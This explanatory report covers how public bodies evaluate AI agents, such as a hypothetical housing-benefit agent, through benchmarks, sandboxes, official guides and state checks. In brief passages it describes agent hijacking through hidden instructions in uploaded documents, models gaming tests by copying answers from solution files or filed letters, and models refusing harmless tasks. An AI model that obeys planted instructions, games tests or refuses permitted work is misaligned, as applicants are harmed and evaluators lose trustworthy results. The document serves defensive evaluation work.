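# Evaluating autonomous AI agents for government use

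## AI agents in government and what an evaluation of one measures

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking successive actions with software tools. In 2025 and 2026, government bodies began to use agents for administrative work, such as issuing certificates or checking benefit applications for missing documents. Evaluating an agent means testing it systematically, before and during use, to learn what it can do, how reliably it does it, and what harm it may cause or let an outsider cause. The methods come mostly from machine-learning research and computer security. Public administration adds further requirements because an agency remains legally responsible for a decision that software prepared.

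Governments' plans for AI agents far exceed their experience with them. *Where should governments start with agentic AI?* (Ommundsen, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini of 350 public-sector organisations, 90 per cent of which planned to explore or deploy agents within two to three years. The figure is better evidence of interest than of use, because "explore" can mean many things and Capgemini helped to produce the framework that the article promotes.

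### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot replies to messages with text. One example is GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about topics such as tax, benefits and visas. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots. A wrong answer can mislead someone badly, but that person still decides whether to act on it. An agent can change a record or send a letter itself, so a mistake may take effect before anyone has read it.

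A hypothetical city council uses an agent to process housing benefit applications. The agent reads an application, checks it against official records, drafts a decision and sends the applicant a letter. It is built around a language model, which only produces text. Software called the scaffold gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The council's scaffold includes tools for opening the case file, querying the income register, calculating entitlement and sending letters.

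When an application arrives, the scaffold sends the model its instructions and the form. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a query to the income register. The scaffold runs the query and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final output or the scaffold stops it, for example at a step limit. The transcript is the full record of the run: instructions, reasoning shown, tool calls, results and final output.

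In older office automation, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, whereas an AI agent's model chooses them as it works. If the payslips show earnings of 1,400 euros a month and the register shows 1,650, the agent might ask for another payslip, accept the register's figure or average the two. Unless the council has written a rule for this, nobody has decided which it should do. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) see such small discretionary choices about which information to include and how to present it as a threat to legitimacy.

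Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition excludes thermostats by requiring actions that consistently serve a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where experts encountered the same disagreement. Some accounts define agents by tool use, others by planning or continual learning. Tabassi and colleagues recommend treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what functions a system can perform and how it fails.

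Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. They illustrate the scheme with models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

| Dimension | What it tracks | ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without external direction or control | 2 | 3 |
| Efficacy | Causal effect on the environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is | 2 | 3 |
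| Goal complexity | Breaking a goal into subgoals, then ordering and balancing them | 3 | 4 |
| Generality | Range of roles and tasks in which the system works well | 3 | 3 |

The council's agent would score 3 for autonomy if an officer approves every decision, because it then relies on a person for the critical determinations. If the council lets it send routine awards without approval and refer only unusual cases to an officer, it scores 4, even though the model hasn't changed. Efficacy is harder to grade. The scheme sorts environments into simulated ones, "mediated" ones, where people carry out the effects, and physical ones. A tool that stops a payment fits none of these well, because no person carries out the effect and nothing physical moves, yet a household may miss its rent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the grades as rough guides and suggest that reversibility might be a useful addition.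 For benefits work, reversibility probably matters more than the type of environment.

### What governments let agents do alone

Ukraine has gone furthest with simple services. Since 14 May 2026, residents have been able to ask for a certificate of residence in a chat in the state's Diia app, and an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model generates the document within minutes. For traffic fines, the agent only notifies the driver and provides a payment link, and the driver pays. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) describes the service as an open beta test. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reports the ministry's count of 3 million users in the first month. This count measures uptake, not how many documents were correct.

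The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its agent further from the final decision. Bracken's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) reports a pilot of a tool for "rote" tasks that arise after the agency has flagged a possible fraud. According to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), existing machine-learning models pick out unusual tax returns, a further check compares them with other data, the agent then assembles its case, and a person makes the decision.

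The closest real counterpart to the invented council is in Germany, where the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS) ran 20 pilot projects in 19 municipalities between March and May 2026. According to the OECD, the agents look for gaps in an application, ask the applicant for whatever is missing, analyse the papers and draft a proposal for the official who decides. *Deutschland kann KI*, the ministry's report on the programme, sorts the products into three levels of autonomy. The lowest level includes tools that turn a recording into minutes, which would not count as agents under most of the definitions above. The highest includes systems that read from and write to other software unaided and work around errors they run into. The AI did not decide cases or issue official notices at any level. In the housing-benefit pilot, in the town of Nettetal, the system still required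 a check by a second person, and a caseworker made the final decision. The results published for that pilot show that 18 of the online form's 180 visitors submitted a complete application, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

Vendors' figures need the same care. An agent at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) handles 100,000 conversations with travellers a month. Robles (2026), in *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month*, reports a claim by the supplier, Salesforce, that the agent resolved 96 per cent of inquiries without passing them to a person. A low rate of escalation could mean that the agent's answers were good, but it could also mean that some travellers left with a wrong answer and did not know it.

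### Capability, reliability, safety and security

The council has to find out four things about its agent, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Capability is whether the agent can do the task at all, such as reaching the correct outcome on an application where that outcome is known. In the German pilot in the district of Borken, an agent sorted applications for help with care costs and then examined the applicants' assets. BMDS reports 76.7 per cent accuracy for separating, naming and classifying the documents and 60 per cent for the asset check, against a target above 90 per cent. It does not state how many applications either figure is based on. Total processing time still fell by 20 per cent, so an agent can evidently save staff time even when it makes many errors, provided that someone catches them.

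Reliability is whether an agent performs the same way every time. Language models usually produce their output with an element of chance, so the same application can take a different course on a second run. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes predictable behaviour across situations, inputs and time as what makes a system usable, and a single success as no proof of it. An average accuracy score does not show whether an agent is consistent. Two agents could each get 90 per cent of cases right but fail in different ways. One always fails on the same tenth of cases, perhaps those with self-employed applicants, and the council can send those to an officer. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any case, so it will treat two households with identical facts differently 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1, if the runs are independent).

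Safety covers harm that can happen without an attacker. Even a highly capable agent might copy another household's income into a letter, or comply when a member of staff asks it to look up a former partner's address. It might also make a silent error, which means delivering a wrong result without signalling uncertainty or passing the case to a person. For example, it might refuse a claim on thin evidence and send the letter without flagging any doubt.

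Security is whether the agent withstands attempts to misuse it. Applicants upload documents, and the model reads them as text alongside its instructions. A tenancy agreement could contain an instruction in white type to approve the claim. This is agent hijacking, an attack that puts instructions into material the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker.

An agent can score well on safety and security tests simply because it lacks capability. If the model can't operate the letter tool, it will send no harmful letters in a safety test and will fail to carry out an attacker's orders in a security test. Both results may no longer hold when the council installs a better model, so a safety or security score is hard to interpret without a capability score from the same system.

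### Why a test of the model is not a test of the system

Developers test their models with their own scaffold, tools and instructions, so the results they publish may not apply to an agency's agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model may have hugely different profiles depending on its environment and tools. If the council's agent can only read the income register, a false instruction in an uploaded file can at worst spoil a draft, but if the same model has permission to send letters and change payments, the instruction can cost somebody money.

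Security shows the problem most clearly because, as Tabassi and colleagues explain, it depends on the model, scaffold, tools, interfaces and environment. They report that agentic systems whose models do well on safety benchmarks often fail when testers attack the whole system. Researchers do not yet know how far strength in one of these layers makes up for weakness in another.

Model tests are still useful because they are easy to consult and can rule out a model that is plainly too weak or too ready to comply with harmful requests. But the council will run a particular version of a model with particular instructions, permissions and records, in an office where staff may or may not read the drafts. A change to any of these can alter the results.

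### Benchmarks, sandboxes and validity

The most common evaluation tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI systems. The council could build one from 500 closed housing-benefit cases and count how often the agent's decision matches the one on file. It would run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox would contain a copy of the income register and a letter tool that doesn't deliver the letters.

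One doubt about the score concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The council wants to know whether the agent applies the benefit rules correctly, but its scoring rule rewards agreement with past officers' decisions. An agent that follows the law therefore loses marks wherever an officer was wrong. An agent can also gain marks by reaching the filed decision for a bad reason.

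External validity is the degree to which a test result holds under real conditions of use. In a sandbox the register always responds and the documents are complete, whereas in an office the register sometimes goes down and applicants send blurred photographs of half a payslip. Rystrøm and colleagues say the size of the gap between benchmark and deployment is unknown, and consider the gap particularly severe in the public sector. Tabassi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot replace trials in realistic settings. The gap is partly inherent to sandboxes, because the isolation that makes them safe also removes much of what makes office work difficult.

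An evaluation can also leave out important tasks. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, research on past failures of automated government often finds that attention went to the decision itself and too little went to the steps before and after it. These failures include the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, the system with which Michigan wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. The council's test should therefore cover reading the documents and wording the letter as well as the calculation.

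### What public bodies owe, and who does the testing

A firm that tests a customer-service agent may care mainly about cost and customer satisfaction. A council that uses an agent to handle housing-benefit claims must also follow the procedure set by law, give reasons for its decisions, treat like cases alike and allow appeals. Firms have some similar duties, for instance under discrimination law, but a housing-benefit applicant cannot take the claim to another council. Given the council's duties, the correct amount is only part of a correct decision. If the agent paid the right sum after opening a record without authority, the case would still count as a success in an accuracy score.

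Appeals raise a problem even when a person makes the decision, because the officer sees the file the agent assembled and may never learn of a document it passed over. In Contestability, Kerry Thornhill discusses the IRS pilot and asks what the agency must keep so that a taxpayer can find out what the agent left out. A full transcript would be a large part of any answer, so public bodies have a reason to test the quality of an agent's records as well as its results.

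Several kinds of organisation evaluate AI agents, and each has its limits. Developers and vendors know their products best but benefit from good results. Safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced AI. They cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network). They focus on advanced AI in general, so a council can use their methods but should not expect them to approve its casework system. Independent evaluators can be separate from both seller and buyer, though Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone will keep them in business.

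Agencies also test their own systems. The Government Digital Service, for example, measured the accuracy, reliability, speed and safety of GOV.UK Chat, and users' trust in it. Agencies may lack specialist staff, and one that has announced a project has an incentive to find it successful. But an outside evaluator cannot test a deployed agent without the agency's help, because only the agency holds the case files, controls the agent's permissions and can watch what its officers do with the agent's drafts.

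## How official guides tell evaluators to plan and report a test

Two official guides cover a test from beginning to end. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, released the first, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The second guide, the International Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on the NIST draft and is aimed particularly at outside evaluators. It is the Network's first best-practice document, and its completion coincided with a members' meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

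Both guides deal with automated evaluations, in which software scores the answers. The method suits the council's 500 closed housing-benefit cases, because a program can compare the agent's award with the correct amount.

### Purpose and construct

Evaluators should first decide why they are testing, because every later step depends on it. The council might want to choose between two models or to know whether officers can rely on the agent's drafts. A ranking is enough to choose between models, even if both scores are a few points too high. To judge the drafts, the council needs to know how many errors will reach its officers and of what kind.

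The purpose also determines which errors matter most. The International Network gives the example of a hiring tool. An employer who fears missing strong candidates wants high recall, the share of suitable candidates that the tool finds. One who wants to filter out weak candidates wants high precision, the share of selected candidates who are suitable. The council faces the same choice when its agent looks for incomplete applications. Suppose 100 of the 500 applications lack a document and the agent flags 120, of which 90 are incomplete. Recall is 90 per cent (90 of 100) and precision is 75 per cent (90 of 120). The agent misses ten incomplete applications, and 30 households get a letter asking for papers they have already sent. Before anyone sees a score, the council should decide as a matter of policy how many needless letters it would accept to catch one more incomplete application.

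The evaluator next defines the measurement construct, the specific ability that the test should measure. The Network asks for a precise definition, a statement of what it excludes, and separate measurements for its components. "Handles housing-benefit applications well" would be too vague. The council could instead write "calculates the correct monthly award from a complete file" and state that this excludes incomplete files and the wording of letters. Even this narrow ability has components, such as reading the documents and applying the rules. If the agent misreads a payslip but applies the rules correctly, the award will be wrong, and a single score would make it look as though the agent did not know the rules. To measure the two separately, the council could give the agent some cases with the income already typed in and compare the results with those from scanned documents.

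The Network's advice here draws on *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The paper makes eight recommendations to benchmark designers, beginning with defining the phenomenon and then measuring only that. On the same reasoning, the Network recommends baselines, because without one nobody can tell whether 90 per cent is a good score. The council could ask experienced officers to decide 100 of the closed cases afresh, without seeing the old decisions. If the officers reach the filed outcome in 91 cases, an agent that reaches it in 90 is doing about as well, and the remaining disagreements may be due to unclear rules or mistakes in the files.

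The Network also considers preregistration good practice. Evaluators write down their experiments, draft a report, and have both approved before they start work with the model. If an agency lowered its pass mark after a disappointing result, preregistration would leave a record of the original mark.

### Choosing the test cases

The Network assumes that most evaluators will use existing tests. It advises them to survey the public benchmarks, many of which are ready to run in the evaluation programs Inspect, from the UK institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. It then advises them to read some of the test items and record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something related, or only predicts the outcome of interest. A public benchmark of tax questions might be related to the council's work, but it would be weak evidence about housing benefit, and the council would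 have to argue for the connection.

A benchmark can also be too easy. If every candidate model scores 98 per cent, the benchmark is saturated, which means it no longer separates the good models from the best. Another problem is contamination, where a model scores well because the test items were in its training data. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. The council's case files help here because a model is unlikely to have seen them, although it may well have seen the benefit rules and published appeal decisions.

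However, private methods and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, an unofficial guide from the AI platform Hugging Face. The council cannot publish real applicants' files, but it could publish its scoring rules and a few invented cases so that outsiders can at least see what counts as a correct answer.

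Evaluators need to decide separately whether software should do the scoring. Automation favours abilities that are easy to score, which may not be the ones that matter. A program can instantly check an award of 412 euros, but it cannot easily tell whether a refusal letter gives reasons that the applicant can understand and contest. If the council scores only the amount, it will probably choose and improve the agent on that basis alone. The Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample and using automated tests to complement manual ones.

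### Fixing the protocol

The evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for the test: which cases to include, how to phrase the instructions, how to run the model and how to score its output. The Network takes three design principles from the NIST draft. The protocol should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use as far as practical, and keep costs under control.

Models should always be scored in the same way, because otherwise a difference between two models may come from the scorers. Giving them identical instructions can be unfair, though. If the council wrote its instructions while working with model A, model B may do badly because the wording does not suit it. The Network would keep the instructions the same when testing the instructions themselves, and adapt them to each model when testing what each can do. For a purchase, the council should probably adapt them, since it would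 do the same after buying.

Evaluators must also decide how many times to run each case and how to combine the results. Repeated runs are necessary because a model's output varies, even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. One way to combine runs is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the agent has a 70 per cent chance of calculating a given award correctly, pass@5 for five independent attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent. This figure would be relevant if someone could pick out the correct attempt without extra work. The council's agent makes one attempt and the applicant gets one letter, so the average across runs (70 per cent) describes its performance much better.

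The protocol should also record less obvious settings that depend on who hosts the model. Companies may host the same model with different limits on how much text it can read, or in a compressed form that costs less to run and may perform worse. Hosts also differ in how long they keep data, which matters to a council that sends them income records.

### Elicitation and the data split

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. A model might fail a case only because the instructions do not specify which month's income counts, and its score would then understate its ability. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes elicitation methods including rewording prompts, changing settings, training the model further, improving the scaffold and breaking the developer's safeguards. The institute wanted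 to find the most that a determined and well-resourced person could get out of a model, and it acknowledged that it was far from doing so.

The council only needs to know how the agent will perform in its own office. The International Network considers elicitation important for this purpose too, as long as the result reflects how the model would perform in practice. It would make little sense to test the agent at the highest "reasoning effort", where the model works through a problem at greater length before it answers, if the council can only afford a lower setting for daily use.

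Elicitation involves trial and error, and the trials need cases of their own. The Network recommends dividing the cases into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 cases, which staff read closely to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80 per cent of the cases, on which they try out instructions and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30 per cent, which they leave alone until tuning is over and use only for the reported score.

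For the council, this could mean 5, 370 and 125 cases. It would have to keep a household's first application and its renewal in the same set, because otherwise the final test would contain a household whose circumstances staff had already tuned the agent for.

The Network describes tuning on the final test cases as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Part of the problem is that the highest score is likely to be partly luck. Suppose the council writes 20 versions of the instructions, each of which would get 80 per cent of cases right in the long run. On a sample of 125 cases, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 125), or about 3.6 percentage points. If the 20 scores are independent, the highest will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, at almost 87 per cent. The council would pick that version and report 87 per cent, but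 it would get only about 80 per cent of new applications right. In practice, all the versions would get many of the same difficult cases wrong, so their scores would differ less and the inflation would be smaller.

Staff also learn the answers. If the agent counts a grandmother's monthly gift as income in one case, somebody may add an instruction about gifts from grandmothers, which fixes that case but may not fix any others. After fifty such repairs, the instructions fit the 125 cases very well, and the score reflects how thoroughly staff have studied those cases. A separate evaluation set avoids both effects, but only the first time staff use it. If they revise the instructions after reading the failures in the final test, the evaluation set becomes a second tuning set, and they need new cases to test the agent again.

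The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the Network says the absolute number of cases usually matters more. The council's 125 final cases may well be too few. Evaluators can check in advance with a power analysis, which calculates how many cases they need to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose the council requires more than 85 per cent accuracy and the agent's true accuracy is 90 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the agent meets the requirement, with a 5 per cent risk of passing an agent whose true accuracy is only 85 per cent, the council needs about 280 cases. It would do better to tune on 200 cases and keep 295 for the final test.

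### Running and debugging

The advice on running a test is mostly good software practice. Evaluators should number each version of the test, start with small runs to find faults, and label every run so that nobody mistakes a trial for the final result. They should keep the complete logs, including those of any LLM judge (a language model that scores the outputs), and record the version of the model, the host, the code and the settings. The council would need these records if an applicant's lawyer asked two years later what the test had covered.

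A test can run without an error message and still produce a meaningless score. Models sometimes score highly without solving the task, for example by looking up the answers online or opening a solution file that someone left in the test environment. The council could easily leave the answer in its own test, because a closed case file normally contains the old decision letter. An agent could copy the award from that letter, so the council would have to remove it and any later correspondence that mentions the amount. Reading transcripts is the main way to discover such faults.

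A score can also be too low because the model refuses a harmless task or the host runs it with the wrong configuration. The Network suggests catching a badly configured model by comparing its results on the exploratory set with published scores, but a set of 2 to 5 cases can reveal only gross failures. An evaluator who suspects a subtler fault would need to run a public benchmark with a few hundred items.

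Wrong answer keys can also distort results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study agent reliability, reports that errors in a customer-service benchmark particularly distorted measurements of whether agents knew when they were likely to fail. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers used only tasks whose keys they had verified, nearly all agents improved on this measure. The council's files contain past officers' mistakes, so it should have someone recheck the filed decisions before it draws conclusions about the agent's confidence.

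### Reporting

NIST's draft has a separate part on reporting. According to the Princeton University researchers, it covers statistical analysis, the sharing of details and data, and "qualified claims", which go no further than the test supports. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST has also published separate guidance, NIST AI 800-3, on statistical models meant to quantify the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely.

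The council might make the bare claim, "The agent is 90 per cent accurate." A qualified version would be, "In one run on 125 complete applications that staff had not used for tuning, the agent calculated 113 awards correctly (90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 84 to 94)." The council would also give the version of the model and the instructions, and state that the test did not cover incomplete files, letters or attempts at manipulation. A councillor who reads the qualified version can see that the true figure may be below a required 85 per cent, and that the result concerns only the easier part of the agent's job.

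### What the guides leave out

NIST says its draft covers agent systems as well as language models, but only when they are tested with automated benchmarks. The International Network excludes agent evaluations from the scope of its document. It says many of its practices apply to them, but agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration.

These questions come up as soon as the council tests the whole agent instead of a single calculation. Someone must decide how many steps the agent may take before a case counts as failed, and what the copy of the income register returns when the agent enters a wrong name. If the agent changes a record in case 12, the council must restore it before case 13, or the result of case 13 will depend on case 12. For guidance, the Network refers readers to the NIST draft, to the 2024 *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*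 by METR, an independent evaluator, and to research papers on agent reliability and on building rigorous agent benchmarks.

The Network also excludes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It does not explain how to build a new evaluation, which is a serious gap for a council unlikely to find a public benchmark of its own benefit rules. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows every step and gets a score of 90 per cent has no advice on whether that is good enough for sending letters. In its early lessons, the AI Security Institute thought the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

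The Princeton University researchers think NIST should go further on agents. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they run each task five times themselves. They also ask that reports distinguish between an agent that assists a person and one that acts alone, since 90 per cent accuracy may be adequate for an assistant but too low for an agent acting alone. They are promoting their own measurement framework, but the case for repeated runs does not depend on it.

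Australia comes closest to a checklist for a government office. In an addendum to its technical standard for AI, the Australian Government sets out what agencies "must" evaluate when they use agents. The criteria follow the parts of the system:

- The agent itself: how often it completes its tasks, whether it stays within its constraints and access rights, how it copes with unexpected inputs, and whether its decisions are traceable.
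- Its tools: whether it picks the right one and passes it accurate parameters, and whether the tool responds consistently and recovers from faults.
- Its environment, meaning the surrounding systems, data and rules: whether they influence the agent badly, and whether their limits hold.
- Its memory: whether it stores, updates and retrieves information correctly, and how long retrieval takes.

The tool criteria would help the council find errors that don't show up in a score for the final award. For example, the agent may query the register for the wrong person with the same surname and still arrive at the right amount because both people earn about the same. Checking the query's parameters would catch this. But the criteria list what to evaluate without giving a sample size, pass mark or procedure. One item, which has agents assess their own output in a second stage of reasoning, describes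 a product feature more than a test. The council would need the Australian list to decide what to examine and the other two guides to decide how to examine it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) for applications built on large language models (LLMs). It covers testing the finished application, which is also what the council has to test. The International Network refers evaluators to the kit for choosing metrics, setting the number of trials and using automatic graders.

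NIST itself has begun to fill the gap on building evaluations. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft published in August (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation"). It describes a four-stage method in which an organisation starts from its own objectives and assembles a series of test events and tools that produce data on the concepts it cares about. The council could use one event for calculations, another for letters and a third for attempts at manipulation.

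| Guide | Audience | Force | Coverage of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Voluntary; draft of January 2026 | Included, but only through automated benchmarks |
| International Network | Outside evaluators | Recommendations | Out of scope, though many practices apply |
| Australian addendum | Australian government agencies | Worded as "agencies must" | Its main subject |
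| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Organisations that build their own assessments | Applied "as needed"; draft of August 2026 | Included among many types of AI |

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched a programme specifically for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives its aims as confident adoption, secure operation on behalf of users, and agents that work smoothly with other systems. The Initiative has three strands: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols; and research on agents' security and identity. Testing has no strand of its own, but it is likely to be part of the security research and to be needed for public confidence in agents' reliability, which NIST names as a condition for adoption. At the launch, CAISI asked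 for information on agent security and announced sessions about barriers to adoption in particular sectors, and NIST promised research and guidelines in the following months.

NIST has since worked on several related subjects, though it is unclear how much of this work belongs to the Initiative. In one project, NIST wants to build automated probes that compare an agent's output with a trusted collection of documents and produce an audit trail from each decision to its supporting evidence. In the council's case, the trail could show an applicant which payslip a figure came from, but it would not necessarily reveal a document that the agent had not used.

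*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second part of a NIST blog series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. Both matter for testing because an evaluator who checks whether an agent stayed within its access rights must be able to tell the agent's actions from an officer's.

Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the US government now uses "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", so readers will find the new term in newer documents. CAISI has apparently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST, NSA and CISA use that name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which offers ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while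 agents are in training or under test.

On 24 November the centre asked for comments on another draft by 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The International Network uses "human uplift" for the difference an AI system makes to what people can do, compared with their usual means. An uplift study at the council would compare officers who use the agent's drafts with officers who don't. That comparison bears more directly on the council's decision than any score the agent achieves alone.

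### Civil-rights groups' criticisms

Eighteen American civil-rights and civil-society organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), welcomed NIST's effort but objected that the draft offers too little guidance on testing for discrimination. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) bases this objection partly on NFHA's own use of the draft to test whether language models that recommend houses steered buyers towards different areas by race. NFHA concluded that the most consequential decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure, because even a flawless test will miss discrimination if its objectives don't include it.

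The groups want evaluators in high-stakes fields to test for disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means the system gives different outputs for inputs that differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The council could test for it by submitting the same application twice under names that suggest different origins. Disparate impact means outcomes are worse for a protected group even though the system applies the same rules to everyone. The agent might misread foreign payslips more often and so make more errors for recent immigrants.

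Disparate impact is much harder to detect with a small test. If 12 of the council's 125 final cases come from recent immigrants and the agent gets 11 of them right, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 99 per cent. Meeting the groups' demand for separate results by protected characteristic therefore requires many more cases, or a test set that deliberately includes more applications from small groups. The council might also lack the data to sort applicants this way.

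In NFHA's trial, automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates, which people found when they checked the raw data. The evaluation would also stop working if the provider withdrew the model used as a judge. The groups therefore ask for human review, red-teaming and field tests alongside benchmarks, monitoring after deployment, and help from legal and compliance staff in designing the evaluation. They also want NIST to recommend what an organisation should do if a test uncovers harm, and to support public benchmarks for housing and other sensitive fields.

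NIST could answer that a general guide to measurement cannot cover the law of every field. The draft already notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on worst-case behaviour, and an evaluator could include discrimination under that heading. The groups consider this too weak and want the draft to name discriminatory outputs as a worst case that evaluators must assess. They argue that developers optimise their systems for whatever the accepted tests measure, so a gap in the guide can lead to the same gap in products. But several of their requests use the word "require", while NIST's guidance is voluntary. Even if NIST adopted them all, an agency could ignore them unless a law or contract made the guide binding.

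When CAISI opened the consultation, it said it did not plan to publish the comments. The letter is public because NFHA released it. NIST was already working on one of the groups' concerns, the monitoring of AI systems after deployment. A NIST report on the subject by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), published in the same month as the letter, describes the methods and even the terminology of such monitoring as still at an early stage.

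## How capability tests are built and scored

A chatbot can be tested with a list of questions and an answer key. An agent changes things, so its test also needs a place for it to act and a way to check afterwards whether it left everything as it should be. Many tests of service agents follow the design of *τ-bench* (2024) (τ is the Greek letter tau), in which an agent deals with a simulated customer under a company's written rules. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) lists the shared parts of such tests: tools, a database, a written policy and a set of tasks, each with a user scenario, a starting state and a description of what the agent should do. The design suits the council because its agent also deals with the public, follows written rules and changes records.

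### One task taken apart

Suppose a tenant applies for housing benefit. The payslips show earnings of 1,400 euros a month, but the income register shows 1,650 because the tenant has moved to a job with shorter hours and the register still has the old salary. The council's rule is that if two sources differ by more than 50 euros, the agent must ask the applicant for proof and use the most recent document. The tenant's new employment contract confirms the lower figure. The correct result is a draft award of 412 euros, awaiting an officer's approval.

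The council first fixes the starting state, meaning everything in the copied case system, register and document store when the run begins. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses a language model to generate starting databases for tests of this type, and requires that every action the agent should take can succeed. For example, a bill must be overdue before the agent requests payment, and a setting the agent should switch on must start switched off, or the correct action would change nothing. In the housing case, the contract must be missing from the file. Otherwise, the agent would have no reason to ask for it, and the test would not show whether it follows the rule.

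The agent then receives its tools and its instructions, which include the council's rules. In τ-bench, the agent can read and change the database only through its tools. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a business workflow test called Thinkingbox, points out that an action can be technically possible and still be against policy. If the council's real letter tool can send a decision that no officer has approved, the sandbox version should allow this too, because otherwise the test hides a mistake that the agent could make at work. Thinkingbox also returns tool errors to the agent instead of repairing them, so the agent has to cope when a query fails.

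A second language model plays the tenant. The council tells it about the new job and the contract, and to send the contract only if the agent asks. The model should have no more information than a real tenant would. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, the simulated user receives the agent's replies but not its reasoning, its tool calls or the database. The simulated user must also keep to the facts of the case, because if it invented a second job, the expected award would be wrong and even a perfect agent would fail.

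A later version, τ²-bench, gives the user tools as well. *MUA-RL* (2025) compares this with technical support, where the customer and the agent both have to act to solve the problem. Benefit applications are similar, since only the tenant can upload the contract.

Finally, the council must decide before the run when it will stop. It might end the run when the agent hands the case to an officer, or after 40 tool calls, and count an unfinished case as failed. The limit affects the score, because an agent allowed only ten calls might fail for checking the register twice.

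### Checking the final database

When the run ends, a program compares the case system with the state that a correct run would have left behind.

| Record | At the start | Expected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Blank | 1,400 euros |
| Proof of income | Two payslips | Two payslips and the contract |
| Draft award | None | 412 euros |
| Status | Open | Waiting for officer |
| Payments | None | None |
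| Other households' records | As copied | Unchanged |

An agent that trusts the register might draft an award of 337 euros and fail. An agent that drafts an award of 412 euros but also starts the payment fails too, although it would pass a test that checked only the amount. An agent that files the contract under another tenant with the same surname fails on the last row.

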